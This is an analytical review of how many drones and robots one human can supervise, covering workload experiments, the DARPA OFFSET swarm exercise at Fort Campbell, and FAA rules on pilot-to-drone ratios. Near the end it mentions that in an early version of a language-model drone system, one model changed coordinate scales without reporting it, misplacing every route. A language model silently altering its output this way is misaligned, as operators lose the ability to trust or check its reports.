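An example with invented numbers shows why the pattern of distraction matters. Two operators are each distracted half the time, and an error becomes irreversible after two minutes. One operator alternates between looking away for a minute and watching for a minute, so she always returns in time. The other alternates between ten minutes away and ten minutes watching. She returns too late to correct any error that begins in the first eight minutes of her absence, which is 40 percent of all errors. This optimistically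 assumes that both operators notice an error as soon as they look, when a bored person may look straight at it and see nothing unusual.

Low workload also makes it tempting to add vehicles, since the calculated fan-out is higher when vehicles need the operator less often. This is fine if the vehicles send fewer requests for help because they make fewer mistakes, but a designer may instead have changed the software so that it no longer sends the requests.

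In the earlier example, 20 vehicles produced 200 recommendations an hour. If the software acted on nine out of ten decisions without asking and referred the tenth to the operator, she would get 20 requests an hour. By the logic of fan-out, she could then supervise 200 vehicles with the same workload as before. Those 200 vehicles would make 2,000 decisions an hour. If 2 percent were still wrong, there would be 40 errors an hour, and only 4 would reach her if errors were no more common among the decisions she sees than among the rest.

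The operator now supervises 200 vehicles instead of 20, with the same utilization and possibly the same result on a workload questionnaire. But 36 errors an hour now go ahead without anyone being asked. She also deals with each vehicle only once an hour, so she has little idea what it was doing before its request arrived. If her employer leaves her with 20 vehicles, she has an error to catch only once every two and a half hours and spends most of her shift under the conditions of the boredom experiment.

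### Help that arrives when it is needed

Adaptive automation is meant to prevent both overload and boredom by adjusting how much the software does to the operator's performance. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested it in a simulated reconnaissance mission with air and ground vehicles. People had to identify targets, plan routes, answer messages and notice changes on a map. If they began to miss too many changes, software took over target recognition. People with adaptive automation noticed more changes and reported a lower workload than people who had the same software running all the time, and both groups did better than people with no automation.

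Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell used signals from the body to detect overload during a simulated attack mission, in a study that also appears in the Vincenzi proceedings. In one condition, help arrived at random times, which made it possible to separate the effect of timing from the effect of getting more help. In the difficult version of the task, people hit more targets and missed fewer weapon release points when help was triggered by signs of overload. They also rated their workload lower than with random help, but this difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.06).

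Lim, Choi and Yang (2019) found a smaller effect in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*. Their software tracked the eyes of 30 people supervising six aircraft, recommended which aircraft to deal with first, and colored the displays to show which aircraft were running out of time. People completed 97.3 percent of 170 short tasks, up from 95.4 percent with an ordinary display, and got 90.4 percent right, up from 88.4, a gain of about three tasks in 170. Because all the features were added at once, the eye tracking may have contributed nothing.

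These experiments show that well-timed help can restore an operator's attention, but they provide much less evidence about whether she can catch the software's own errors. Adaptive automation gives the software more to do when the operator is least able to check it. If the target recognition that takes over is wrong 2 percent of the time, she will be too busy to notice. An experimenter could test this by making the aid fail just after it switches on.

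### Making people look

Better evidence supports handing work back to the person as a way to catch errors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures of Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, describe an older experiment in which people flew a simulator while automation monitored the engines. Some had to monitor the engines by hand for ten minutes midway through the session, and afterward they detected significantly more of the automation's errors than people whose automation had run throughout.

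An operator with one aircraft can spare ten minutes to fly it manually. With 20 vehicles, ten minutes on each would take three hours and 20 minutes, and the other 19 would be unsupervised while she controlled one. A quicker alternative would be to occasionally hide the software's recommendation until the operator has made her own decision, so that she practices judging without having to steer.

A designer could also plant known errors among the recommendations, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching the vehicles. Airport security similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Adding six planted errors an hour to the four real ones would make checking more rewarding and give the employer a measured catch rate, which a workload questionnaire cannot provide. But each planted error takes up the supervisor's time, and people replanned worse when Clare and colleagues prompted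 them too often, so the number has to stay small.

### Showing reasons and doubts

Explanations from the software are meant to help people check its recommendations faster and better. Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested them in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Software offered two plans for each mission of a mixed group of vehicles, and the plan it recommended was wrong in three missions out of eight. People chose better when the software also showed the reasoning behind its recommendation, and better still when it added how uncertain the recommendation was. They took no longer to decide and reported no higher workload.

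This is encouraging, but an operator who sees the software fail in three missions out of eight has good reason to read the explanation. If the failure rate were 2 percent, she might stop reading it. Even three extra seconds per recommendation would add ten minutes to the time she spends on 200 checks each hour.

Showing uncertainty seems more promising for a large fleet because it can show the supervisor where to look. In the strike simulation, the software's predictions of busy periods were fairly reliable for the next five minutes but not for 10 to 15 minutes ahead. The display showed all the predictions the same way, and people under pressure treated them as equally likely.

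Suppose the software marks the 40 recommendations it is least sure of, and these include 3 of the 4 errors. The operator can check them properly in ten minutes and catch 2.7 errors on average, compared with 3.6 if she spends 50 minutes checking everything. That is a very good use of her time. But the software was confident about the fourth error, and she is less likely to find it than she would be without the marks, because she has less reason to check unmarked recommendations. If confident errors are common, or are the most dangerous ones, the marks could do more harm than good.

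The flags in *FleetScape* and the touch signals for hazards, both tested in 2026, direct attention well, but only when the system detects that something is wrong.

A remedy can also increase trust without improving anyone's judgment. Zhang and colleagues showed ten experienced drone operators videos of 6 and 12 delivery drones and asked who should do each part of the job. For three of the five parts, operators who trusted the automation more wanted it to do more of the work. Workload did not predict their answers, but a study of only ten people watching videos could easily have missed an effect. The link with trust makes sense. If an explanation persuades operators without helping them judge the automation, they will delegate more and check less.

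Trust that matches the software's real reliability is a better goal, and people can reach it. Dixon and Wickens's students, who had been told roughly what to expect, estimated the reliability of the 80 percent alarm at 82 percent and that of the two 60 percent alarms at 54 and 56 percent. But a person can know how often an alarm fails without knowing when it has failed, and the students who had judged their alarm accurately still took more than 23 seconds to notice the failures it missed.

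## The DARPA field exercise: one commander and more than 100 robots

Almost all the experiments described so far used simulated vehicles. In November 2021, a single commander at a time directed a large group of real robots around a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base in Tennessee. This was the last field exercise of DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) program. According to *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight*, DARPA envisions small infantry units using large teams of air and ground robots in cities.

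Two groups of contractors built complete systems for DARPA. Northrop Grumman led one group, which tested its system at five urban training ranges over four years. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes that system. Raytheon BBN led the other group, which included Oregon State University and the company SIFT. The data on human workload come from the Raytheon group. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can.

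The swarm at Fort Campbell had up to 139 aircraft, 44 ground robots and 100 virtual vehicles, which existed only in software but appeared on the commander's display beside the real ones. The robots were small commercial models that cost about $750 to $3,900 each.

Printed tags on walls and boxes around the town represented civilians, enemy fighters, bombs and clues. Cameras could read the tags much like QR codes. Some tags had Bluetooth transmitters that could "neutralize" a robot that got too close. The robot then had to stop its task until a "medic" revived it.

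### One order, from the menu to the battery change

The commander worked on the second floor of a cinder-block building, out of sight of the robots. A virtual reality headset showed a miniature of the town, like the sand tables officers use to plan battles. To find out what was on the outside of a building, the commander pointed a hand controller at it and chose "Surveil," one of the system's plays, which the team called tactics. Other plays sent robots to surround a building or explore its interior.

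The order goes to the dispatcher, a program that turns it into instructions for individual vehicles. The commander can name the vehicles, give the order to a labeled group, or leave the choice to the dispatcher. This play requires a certain number of aircraft with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. The dispatcher picks suitable aircraft close to the building, whatever their model.

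Each aircraft then plans its own route with an algorithm called RT-RRT*, which grows a branching set of possible paths and keeps revising it as the aircraft moves. The aircraft climbs above the roofs and power lines, crosses the town and descends beside the building. When its camera reads a tag, the aircraft reports the find over LTE, the technology behind 4G phones. Software looks up what the tag represents, and an icon appears at the tag's location in the miniature town. If the tag represents an enemy, a ring around the icon shows how close a robot can safely go.

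The drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, while shifts lasted up to three and a half hours. In *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an Oregon State University interview, Adams explains that a drone with a low battery automatically requests a replacement. If the task needs constant coverage, the drone stays until the replacement arrives. With 80 drones in the air and 15 minutes of flight per battery, a replacement would be due every 11 seconds on average, too often for a commander to arrange by hand. Somebody still has to change the battery after each drone lands.

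Takeoff was harder because dozens of vehicles leaving together got in one another's way. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) explains that DARPA limited the size of the launch zone and the time for deployment so that the teams would have to solve this traffic problem. A blocked vehicle first tried to find its own way out. If it stayed stuck, the commander could stop it, send it home, or issue a "Nudge," which made an aircraft climb a little and plan a new route.

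The team wrote a mission plan beforehand and refined it in simulation. The plan grouped many plays into phases, typically searching the town, locating an important target and then securing it. The commander pressed a virtual button to start the plays for each phase or each part of the town, and added her own plays as information came in.

### Thirty-one minutes of overload in seventeen hours

The two commanders each wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software turned these signals into an estimate of overall workload. An estimate of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

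Twelve shifts produced 12,181 usable estimates, of which 377 were in the overload range and none in the underload range. Adams and colleagues give the overload share as 3.2 percent, but it is 3.1 percent. They seem to have divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. At five seconds each, the 377 estimates amount to about 31 minutes of overload in almost 17 hours.

Adams and colleagues also write that the commanders' workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently." This is compatible with their being overloaded 3 percent of the time, because each overload could have been brief. If the average one lasted 15 seconds, for example, there would have been about 126 of them, or one every eight minutes.

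In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams says that each crossing lasted just a few minutes, and in the interview she says three to five. The longest episode lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, which fits her estimate, but most must have been much shorter. If every episode had lasted at least three minutes, there could have been no more than about ten, which is too few to call frequent.

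The overload was also concentrated in certain periods. On November 16, important visitors watched the first 35 minutes of a shift, and 16 percent of the estimates from that period showed overload. At other times the commanders had little to do. On November 17, network failures kept nearly all the physical robots on the ground for the first hour and a half, and the 97 percent of estimates that were normal include much of that time.

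The table shows the overload share for six of the twelve shifts, calculated from the counts that Adams and colleagues report.

| Shift | Physical vehicles | Virtual vehicles | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 11, 15:00 | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| November 14, 08:00 | up to 93 | up to 118 | 0.5% |
| November 16, 10:00 | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| November 17, 12:00 | 118 planned, later 81 | up to 125 | 6.1% |
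| November 18, 10:00 | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| November 18, 13:30, two commanders | 140 | 50 | 0% |

The highest share came from a shift with only 26 vehicles, all of them virtual, which the team ran in a hotel conference room because of rain. Overload did not consistently rise with the number of vehicles. The number may still have mattered, because the commander, the mission plan and the state of the network also changed between shifts. The last row covers only one of the two people who shared the work.

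The commanders' activities at peak workload are more informative. The highest workload estimate came at 10:07 on November 16, when the commander was trying to find out which aircraft over the launch area were still blocked, and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been neutralized. The longest overload of that shift lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander tried to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed batteries. The longest overload in any shift came the next day, when the same commander was creating plays for 30 virtual vehicles on a system that kept failing.

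In all three cases, the difficulty was finding out what had happened to the vehicles or getting the system to work. Launching a prepared plan was easier. Adams says in the interview that a commander's workload rose while she prepared a play and dropped once she had issued it, but that launching a mission plan did not visibly change it.

Some of the overload on November 16 was also avoidable. A commander would normally wait for blocked vehicles to free themselves, but with visitors watching, this commander stepped in early to get the swarm moving over the town.

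### Gaps in the workload estimates

The estimates combine five kinds of workload: cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical. Adams and colleagues could not measure visual workload because the headset had no eye tracker and left no room for one. They instead used a fixed value, the average from a model of one person supervising a single large drone, so the visual estimate could not rise when the commander had too much to look at. This is a serious gap because the job consists largely of watching, and one commander rated vision as the largest part of the workload, at 35 percent.

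The noise meter stopped recording at some point in every shift. In the five shifts with any usable readings, only 21.9 percent of the readings were usable. Adams and colleagues replaced the rest with random values spread around the average of the usable ones. The resulting data probably have about the right average, but they don't show what the commander was hearing at any given moment. The noise data also went into the estimate of cognitive workload, so the problem affected that estimate too.

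Speech data were missing for some shifts too, including all those in the hotel. The 9.5 percent in the table therefore deserves some caution.

Other errors made workload look too high. The software used heart rate and breathing to estimate physical workload, but stress raises both. At 10:43 on November 16, during the longest overload of that shift, estimated physical workload was above 60, although the commander was not moving nearly enough to justify it. Adams and colleagues attribute this to stress and fatigue, so stress may account for part of the measured overload.

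The software and its overload threshold of 60 came from a laboratory task in which people supervised one simulated aircraft. Nobody has shown that a swarm commander's performance begins to suffer at 60, and the overload share depends heavily on that threshold. The estimates averaged 46.6, with a standard deviation of about 6.4. If the estimates followed a bell curve, lowering the threshold from 60 to 55 would make the overload share about five times as large.

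The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes, but their ratings did not agree well with the sensor-based estimates. The hotel shift with the most overload had the highest average estimate of the twelve shifts (51.9) and the lowest average self-rating (22.1 on a scale of 100). Across all twelve, the correlation between the two averages is about −0.1, so shifts that the commanders rated as harder were no more likely to have high estimates. Twelve shifts and two commanders are too few to determine which measure is wrong, but these results give little reason to trust either as a measure of overload.

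Adams and colleagues argue that the estimates respond to the work, because they rose when the commanders were busier. The minute-by-minute accounts of three shifts partly support this. But in a shift with network failures, blocked aircraft and radio calls, it is easy to find an event to explain a peak. In a stronger test, another person would mark the difficult moments from video without seeing the estimates.

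Ratings collected every ten minutes are also likely to miss a 30-second overload. On November 17, a rating was due just as the estimates were high, but the experimenter was distracted and did not collect it.

In interviews after the exercise, the commander with 263 of the 377 overload estimates did not recall ever being too overloaded to perform well. The other commander, with 114, described feeling "red lined" when the system could not choose vehicles reliably.

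### Which hundred robots, and which one person?

The largest deployment for which Adams and colleagues have data was on the afternoon of November 18. Both commanders directed the swarm together, one taking the west side of their area and the other the east. They deployed 110 different vehicles out of the 190 available. ZME Science instead describes the deployment as 110 drones, 30 ground vehicles and up to 50 additional vehicles.

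The workload data for that shift come from only one of the two commanders, not the one who launched the mission plan. That commander said sharing the work lowered the load. The other said it raised the load, because the two had to talk more and it was sometimes unclear whose order had caused something near the boundary. With one commander's data missing, the shift provides little evidence about whether a second person helps.

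The Northrop Grumman team had another 181 robots in the other half of the town that afternoon, so more than 300 physical robots were present, but no one person commanded them all.

Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* reported that one person directed 130 robots at Fort Campbell. Adams and colleagues list no shift in which one commander had that many physical robots, although the team also ran shifts without collecting data. The closest listed shift was on November 17, when the team planned to use 118 physical robots but had 81 after the network recovered.

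Earlier in that shift, one commander had more than 100 vehicles carrying out orders at the same time, but they were all virtual. Virtual vehicles always carried out their tasks and could not block one another. On November 16, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, real and virtual, over two hours. Oregon State University mentions up to 250 vehicles at once, which matches the system's design goal but is more than in any shift in the published data.

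It is safer to say that one commander at a time directed a swarm of about 80 to 90 physical robots, often with a few dozen virtual ones. That is still remarkable, because the best fleet size in the search experiments was around eight, and those robots did not have to deal with wind.

The commander also had a lot of help. Safety spotters watched the robots in the field, other people changed batteries, and someone walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive neutralized aircraft. The experimenter relayed radio messages to and from the commander. A team leader often decided which play to issue, for example by asking for a search of a particular building. The exercise therefore does not show that one person could run such a swarm alone.

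Both commanders had worked on the project since it began in 2017, had helped develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Adams and colleagues explain that they had to use team members because of safety, cost and the unfinished state of the technology. This is reasonable, but a developer knows why a vehicle might ignore an order and can sometimes fix the problem immediately. On November 17, when the display failed to show a play, the commander repaired it during the shift, which an ordinary soldier or firefighter would have needed help to do.

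The printed tags made the commander's job easier too. When a camera reads a tag correctly, the software can identify the object with certainty by looking up a number. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognize real people and bombs might make more mistakes, which could raise the commander's workload. The team tried live video in earlier exercises, but poor pictures and limited bandwidth made it of little use outdoors. The commander therefore couldn't look at an object to check what the software had reported.

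Adams and colleagues also report few details about mission outcomes. They write that the commanders successfully completed the missions. On November 16, the aim was to launch every working robot at once and keep as many as possible active while the visitors watched. In the first 35 minutes, 74 of the 91 physical robots set off, many of them more than once, but tags soon neutralized a large number. On November 18, a commander ordered five aircraft to deal with a target that required several robots at once, but only one took off.

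For the three shifts they examine closely, Adams and colleagues report the number of active vehicles, plays and blockages minute by minute. They do not report what share of the tags the swarm found or how many of its mistakes the commander caught. The exercise therefore provides much better evidence of whether the commander could keep up than of whether she could correct the robots in time.

*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems*, a later paper from the same research program, appeared in IEEE Transactions on Field Robotics in November 2024. Shane Clark, who led the Raytheon team, is one of its authors. The paper deals with instructions that stay the same whatever the size of the swarm, so the workload evidence still comes from the two commanders at Fort Campbell.

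### Counting plays and exceptions

Clark told Popular Science that the operator dealt with the swarm "as a collective, not as individuals." A DARPA slide compares a swarm's mission to a game and its tactics to plays. Adams likens the commander to a quarterback who chooses a play the team already knows and adjusts it to the weather and the defense.

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman had developed this idea years earlier under the name Playbook. They wanted people to be able to delegate to automation as they would to a trained team. A supervisor with little time can just name the play, while one with more time can add details, such as which vehicle to use or which area to avoid. The three ways of assigning vehicles at Fort Campbell offered a similar choice.

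With plays, the number of vehicles is no longer the best measure of the commander's work. She has to set up plays, and she has to deal with exceptions, meaning vehicles that need her personally. Suppose she keeps *P* plays running, each of which takes *a* seconds to set up and lasts *D* seconds. She also has *N* vehicles, each of which needs her for *b* seconds once every *M* seconds. Her utilization is then:

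*u* = *P* × *a* / *D* + *N* × *b* / *M*

Suppose the commander keeps eight plays running, and each takes a minute to prepare and lasts 20 minutes. Preparation then takes up 40 percent of her time. If each of 80 vehicles also needs her attention for a minute every four hours, these exceptions take up another 33 percent. She is busy 73 percent of the time, which may be manageable.

Now suppose she has 160 vehicles in the same eight plays. The plays still take 40 percent of her time, but the exceptions now take 67 percent, for a total of 107 percent. To manage the larger swarm, she needs vehicles that solve more of their own problems. If each one needed her help only once every 16 hours, the total would fall to about 57 percent.

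This agrees with Adams's own explanation in the interview. She says the result did not surprise her because she had long expected that people could supervise many vehicles if the vehicles could recover from unexpected events on their own. The exercise is better evidence for that idea than for 100 as a general limit or target.

Suppose the commander can't rely on the dispatcher and has to select the ten vehicles for each play individually, at ten seconds each. Setting up a play then takes 160 seconds instead of 60. By the same calculation, eight plays would need 107 percent of her time, before she handles any exceptions.

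At Fort Campbell, the dispatcher treated real and virtual vehicles alike and would assign either to a play. In one of the early mixed shifts, the commander had to go through the launch area and start only virtual aircraft, because starting a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. Both commanders said selecting individual vehicles added to their workload. One called it tedious and error-prone, and said it left no attention for anything else.

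Some tasks require individual control even if the dispatcher works well, because a play that moves a group of robots to a street doesn't help much with small adjustments to one robot's position. To disarm certain targets, for example, a ground robot had to get close enough for its Bluetooth signal to work without being neutralized itself. The commanders found it hard to place robots that precisely, partly because the GPS positions on the display were inexact.

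The formula treats exceptions as separate events, but in the field many had a common cause. On November 17, drones of an older model began falling soon after launch, probably because of the wind. The right response was to recall every drone of that model, which could in principle be done with one order, however many were in the air. But the display was not receiving the vehicles' positions, and the commander had to change a communication setting before trying to recall them.

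Group commands therefore help with a fault shared by many vehicles only if the system that carries the commands still works. When the network fails, the commander loses track of every vehicle at once. On another occasion, the positions on the display were at least 30 seconds out of date, but the team kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," one commander said. Spare capacity on average (utilization was 57 percent) does little to help in that situation.

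The commander could not change the mission plan from inside the headset, so if the swarm found something unexpected, she had to create new plays alongside the plan. Launching the plan took little effort, partly because it left her little to decide. One commander said that starting a mission took little work but caused a lot of anxiety, because one wrong signal could have serious consequences.

### A sand table and a sentence

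Better interfaces could reduce the time a commander spends setting up plays and finding out what went wrong. *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023), another study from the OFFSET program, starts from the premise that people still have to direct a partly autonomous swarm before and during a mission. Two systems from 2026 take different approaches to making this easier.

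FleetScape, which the six pilots used to inspect buildings with up to 15 simulated drones, also has a miniature town as its main display. The pilot sees the town through a mixed-reality headset, which leaves the real room visible. Xu and colleagues say that, unlike FleetScape, the OFFSET interface did not let a commander control a single vehicle without losing sight of the mission.

Their study also measured awareness directly, which the OFFSET study did not. Pilots' awareness of the mission held up better than their awareness of the drones' condition. The pilots' average score for mission awareness was 0.76 with five drones and 0.70 with fifteen. With more drones, they got better at saying which buildings had drones working on them (from 0.65 to 0.80) but worse at saying how many buildings had finished surfaces (from 0.85 to 0.58).

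The improvement may not reflect better awareness. With 15 drones and only five buildings, most buildings probably had a drone, so a pilot who named nearly all of them would often have been close. The pilots' average rating of their own awareness fell as the fleet grew, from 7.7 with five drones to 4.8 with 15.

FleetScape has no plays for groups of drones, but two of the pilots asked for a similar way to group the drones by building and control each group as a unit. With five groups of three, a pilot would have five things to follow instead of fifteen, at least until a drone lost its GPS signal. Most of the professional pilots still considered five drones realistic for actual flights. One said that ten would be pushing it and that he would fly fifteen only in a simulator. These numbers are far below 100, but the FleetScape pilots were responsible for each drone's safety and had to fix GPS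 errors by hand.

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves the operator even less to do. She types one sentence, such as a request to check whether any of the houses are on fire. A language model interprets the request and writes short programs to carry it out. A second model, which can interpret images, marks places on an aerial map for the drones to inspect. Ordinary software then divides these places among up to five drones, and a small model on each drone checks the camera pictures for fire.

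The simulated drones found the incident in 244 of 255 missions, or 95.7 percent. Sautenkov and colleagues tested no human operators, so the study provides no evidence about operators' workload, awareness or ability to catch mistakes. They acknowledge this and describe their statements about operators as hypotheses.

In their results, a typical mission returned 37 pictures, not all of which showed the incident. In the median wildfire mission, 57 percent did. The operator would no longer have to plan routes, but she would have to sort the pictures. If she spent ten seconds on each, checking all 37 would take about six minutes, almost as long as the flight itself with three drones.

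The 11 failed missions would be harder for the operator to notice. In five of them, the model marked no place near the incident, so no drone flew over it. She sees the marked places before launch, but she would have to notice that one was missing. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident, but the onboard model failed to report it.

A command written as a sentence is also less predictable than a play. "Surveil" starts the same procedure every time, so a commander can learn where it tends to fail. When a commander asks for the houses to be checked, the model selects what to inspect, and its selection may differ next time. In an early version of the system, a model also wrote the code for the routes, and one model changed the scale of the coordinates without reporting it, which put every route in the wrong place. The researchers gave that job to fixed software, much as the OFFSET team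 had done with its dispatcher.

For this task, the number of useful drones may be lower than the number a person can supervise. Sautenkov and colleagues found that flight time in seconds was approximately:

*T* = 332 + 174 / *N*

Here *N* is the number of drones. The 332 seconds are mostly travel to and from the search area, which each drone must make regardless of how many others there are. A second drone saves 87 seconds, a fifth saves about 9, and a hundredth would save almost nothing. A larger area would make more drones worthwhile, but an employer should check whether extra drones would save enough time before asking how many one operator can handle.

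Sautenkov and colleagues plan to compare typed commands with hand-drawn routes, measuring planning time, workload and how well people detect errors. The missions in which a drone passed over the incident without reporting it would be especially useful in such a study, because an operator who received no picture of a fire could easily conclude that there wasn't one.

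## Delivery and police drones: how civil aviation sets the ratio

United States law sets the default ratio at one drone per person. Section 107.35 of the federal aviation regulations, as *GURU* summarizes it, forbids anyone to handle the controls, serve as the responsible pilot or act as visual observer for more than one small drone at a time without a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A company flying five drones at once without a waiver therefore needs five pilots and, if the flights call for observers, five observers.

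A waiver lets a particular operator depart from the rule under stated conditions, and drone light shows depend on these waivers. Audronis and Abramovitz, in *A New Air Traffic Control*, write that each show needs its own FAA inspection and certification, which they consider impractical for everyday commercial work. Their company develops software for flying several drones at once, so it would benefit from a looser rule.

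### Four police drones per pilot

In September 2025, the Las Vegas police received FAA approval for one pilot to oversee up to four drones at once. The New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026. The FAA has also created a streamlined process for public safety agencies, and 12 more have received approval, including the police in New York City, San Francisco and Oklahoma City. This account comes from *The BVLOS revolution continues*, sponsored content by Skydio, which makes the drones. It does not reproduce the FAA's documents, so the conditions may be stricter than it suggests.

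According to Skydio, the approvals build on earlier ones for single drones. Those earlier approvals keep the drones below about 200 feet or within 50 feet of a structure, where crewed aircraft rarely fly. The drones also pick up the position signals that many crewed aircraft broadcast.

Often only one of the pilot's drones needs her attention. For example, when the drone over an emergency runs low on battery, she can send a second to replace it while software flies the first one home. She can also start up to four pre-programmed inspections or patrols and watch their progress. With one click, she can pause all the drones, make them descend or send them home.

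Four drones per officer seems reasonable for work like this, but it would be much more doubtful if the officer had to watch live video of four emergencies at once. The approvals concern safe flight, and an officer could fly four drones safely while missing most of what their cameras showed.

### Delivery fleets and the coming rule

Delivery companies hope for much higher ratios. According to NASA slides, US regulations limit operations in which several people share many aircraft, and early examples took place abroad, run by Zipline in Ghana and Wing in Australia.

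In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) explains that Part 108 would replace case-by-case exemptions with general standards. The final version is due by December 7, 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the White House's regulatory office has been reviewing it since July 10.

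The final rule may not change much from the proposal. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* quotes a senior transportation official as saying that what the public has seen "is very much what's coming." The article's list of subjects the rule will cover includes aircraft manufacturing, separation distances and record-keeping, but not the number of drones per pilot.

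### Why NASA's researchers have not named a number

Michael Politowicz, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, told Aerospace America that measuring a safe ratio for the FAA to write into its rules had turned out to be much harder than his team expected.

His team flew five drones at once, with each supervisor monitoring only one, and then simulated one supervisor monitoring several. After seeing still pictures of a display with ten vehicles, operators said that monitoring so many would significantly reduce their attention to the rest of the control station. The team concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new interface.

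Politowicz said there was no single answer, because the number depends on what the operator has to do. Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who heard the presentation, took it to mean that more than four aircraft would be problematic, but opinions about still pictures can't establish a limit.

The number of vehicles one person can supervise also depends on what counts as success. In NASA's traffic-avoidance experiment, Monk and colleagues also had pilots fly to places on a map, circle each for four or five minutes, and move on.

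| | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed in 40 minutes | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Extra time spent circling | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Time off course after avoiding traffic | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Conflicts in which an aircraft came too close | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |

Pilots completed the most missions with five aircraft, and only one of the three losses of safe distance came from a slow response. But with five, each aircraft circled for more than three and a half minutes longer than necessary, and the pilots said three was about the most they could comfortably manage. An employer could therefore use the same data to justify either three or five aircraft per pilot.

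Better software could have saved much of the wasted time. Pilots had to time each aircraft's circling and then send it to the next place, and with several aircraft they could not watch the timers closely. Monk and colleagues write that automating these steps would have saved the extra circling. They also suggest an automatic return to course after a pilot has avoided traffic. Pilots had to remember to send the aircraft back, with no sound to signal that the danger had passed. A software update could change the best ratio, which is a good reason not to fix one number in a regulation.

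A NASA-sponsored working group also began by looking for an ideal ratio. Its leader, Samantha Emerson of the contractor Aptima, says in Unmanned Airspace's *How many drones/pilotless eVTOLs can a single operator manage?* that the answer also depends on nearby air traffic, the size of the area and the operator's role. In one set of operations the group discussed, the need to communicate affected workload and performance more than the number of aircraft did. A pilot who has to talk to air traffic control about every turn plausibly has much more to do than one who never does, even if both supervise five drones.

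The group is now developing simulations of when people have to step in. Before applying to the FAA, a company could simulate its planned operation thousands of times and see how often people step in too late. The result would apply only to that operation, but it would be more useful than a general ratio if the simulation included the rare events that cause the most trouble.

### Watching 76 delivery drones

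Delivery drones can need so little help that their number hardly seems to affect the pilot's workload. *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues, 2025) modeled one pilot supervising a large fleet over a city. According to its abstract, the number of aircraft had a small effect on workload, and other demands on the pilot's thinking and vision seemed to explain the changes in workload.

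Several members of the same group describe a model of this kind in more detail in a report on an experiment with Wing. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, started with a modeling program that added the same amount of workload for every drone. They considered this unrealistic for drones that look after themselves, and replaced it with a logarithm:

*w* = *a* × (1 + *r* × ln *n*)

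Here *w* is the workload of monitoring *n* drones, *a* is the workload of monitoring one, and *r* determines how quickly workload grows. They set *r* at 0.5, based on the Fort Campbell exercise and earlier research for the FAA. Monitoring 30 drones is 2.7 times as much work as monitoring one, and monitoring 76 is 3.2 times as much. Going from 30 to 76 adds only 17 percent to the workload, whereas the original program would have multiplied it by about two and a half.

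The small effect of fleet size in such a model is therefore largely an assumption. The researchers justify it by saying that visual search is efficient, which makes sense if the pilot scans a map for a drone that stands out. But if she has to check each drone's battery, doubling the number of drones doubles the time.

The table shows some of the model's predictions. As at Fort Campbell, 60 or more counts as overload.

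| | About 30 drones | About 76 drones |
|---|---|---|
| First ten minutes of routine flying | 65 | 82 |
| One crewed aircraft approaches | 82 | 102 |
| Two crewed aircraft approach | 102 | 119 |
| Weather turns bad | 85 | 98 |

When a pilot is supervising 30 drones, the approach of two crewed aircraft raises predicted workload by about 37 points, while adding 46 drones during routine flying raises it by 17. But part of the 37-point increase comes from assuming that the pilot deals with each crewed aircraft separately.

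The experiment tested these predictions on six Wing pilots in the company's simulator. Each pilot supervised about 30 airborne drones for an hour, then an average of 76 for another hour. Adams and colleagues estimated workload from body sensors, eye tracking and sound, much as Julie Adams's team had at Fort Campbell. The model had predicted overload throughout, but estimated workload never reached that level, and overall workload did not differ significantly between the two fleet sizes.

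The main reason is probably that the pilots had little to do for individual drones. Software assigned and flew the deliveries. A pilot could stop new departures or order drones to land immediately, but the experiment left out the landing order. With the larger fleet, 54 percent of the pilots' glances went to the display of crewed aircraft and 19 percent to the display of Wing's drones. They were mostly supervising the airspace, which was the same size for 30 drones as for 76.

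Adams and colleagues go too far in claiming that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones worsen a pilot's performance. Every pilot flew the larger fleet second, after an hour of practice, so practice may have hidden the effect of the extra drones. Six pilots are also too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Several pilots were slow to react when the weather turned bad. They were supposed to stop new departures when the report on their screen changed to high winds or low cloud. In the sessions with 30 drones, four of the six pilots answered wrongly when asked about this two minutes after the change. Three still answered wrongly after more than five minutes, apparently because they had not noticed the change or had not acted on it.

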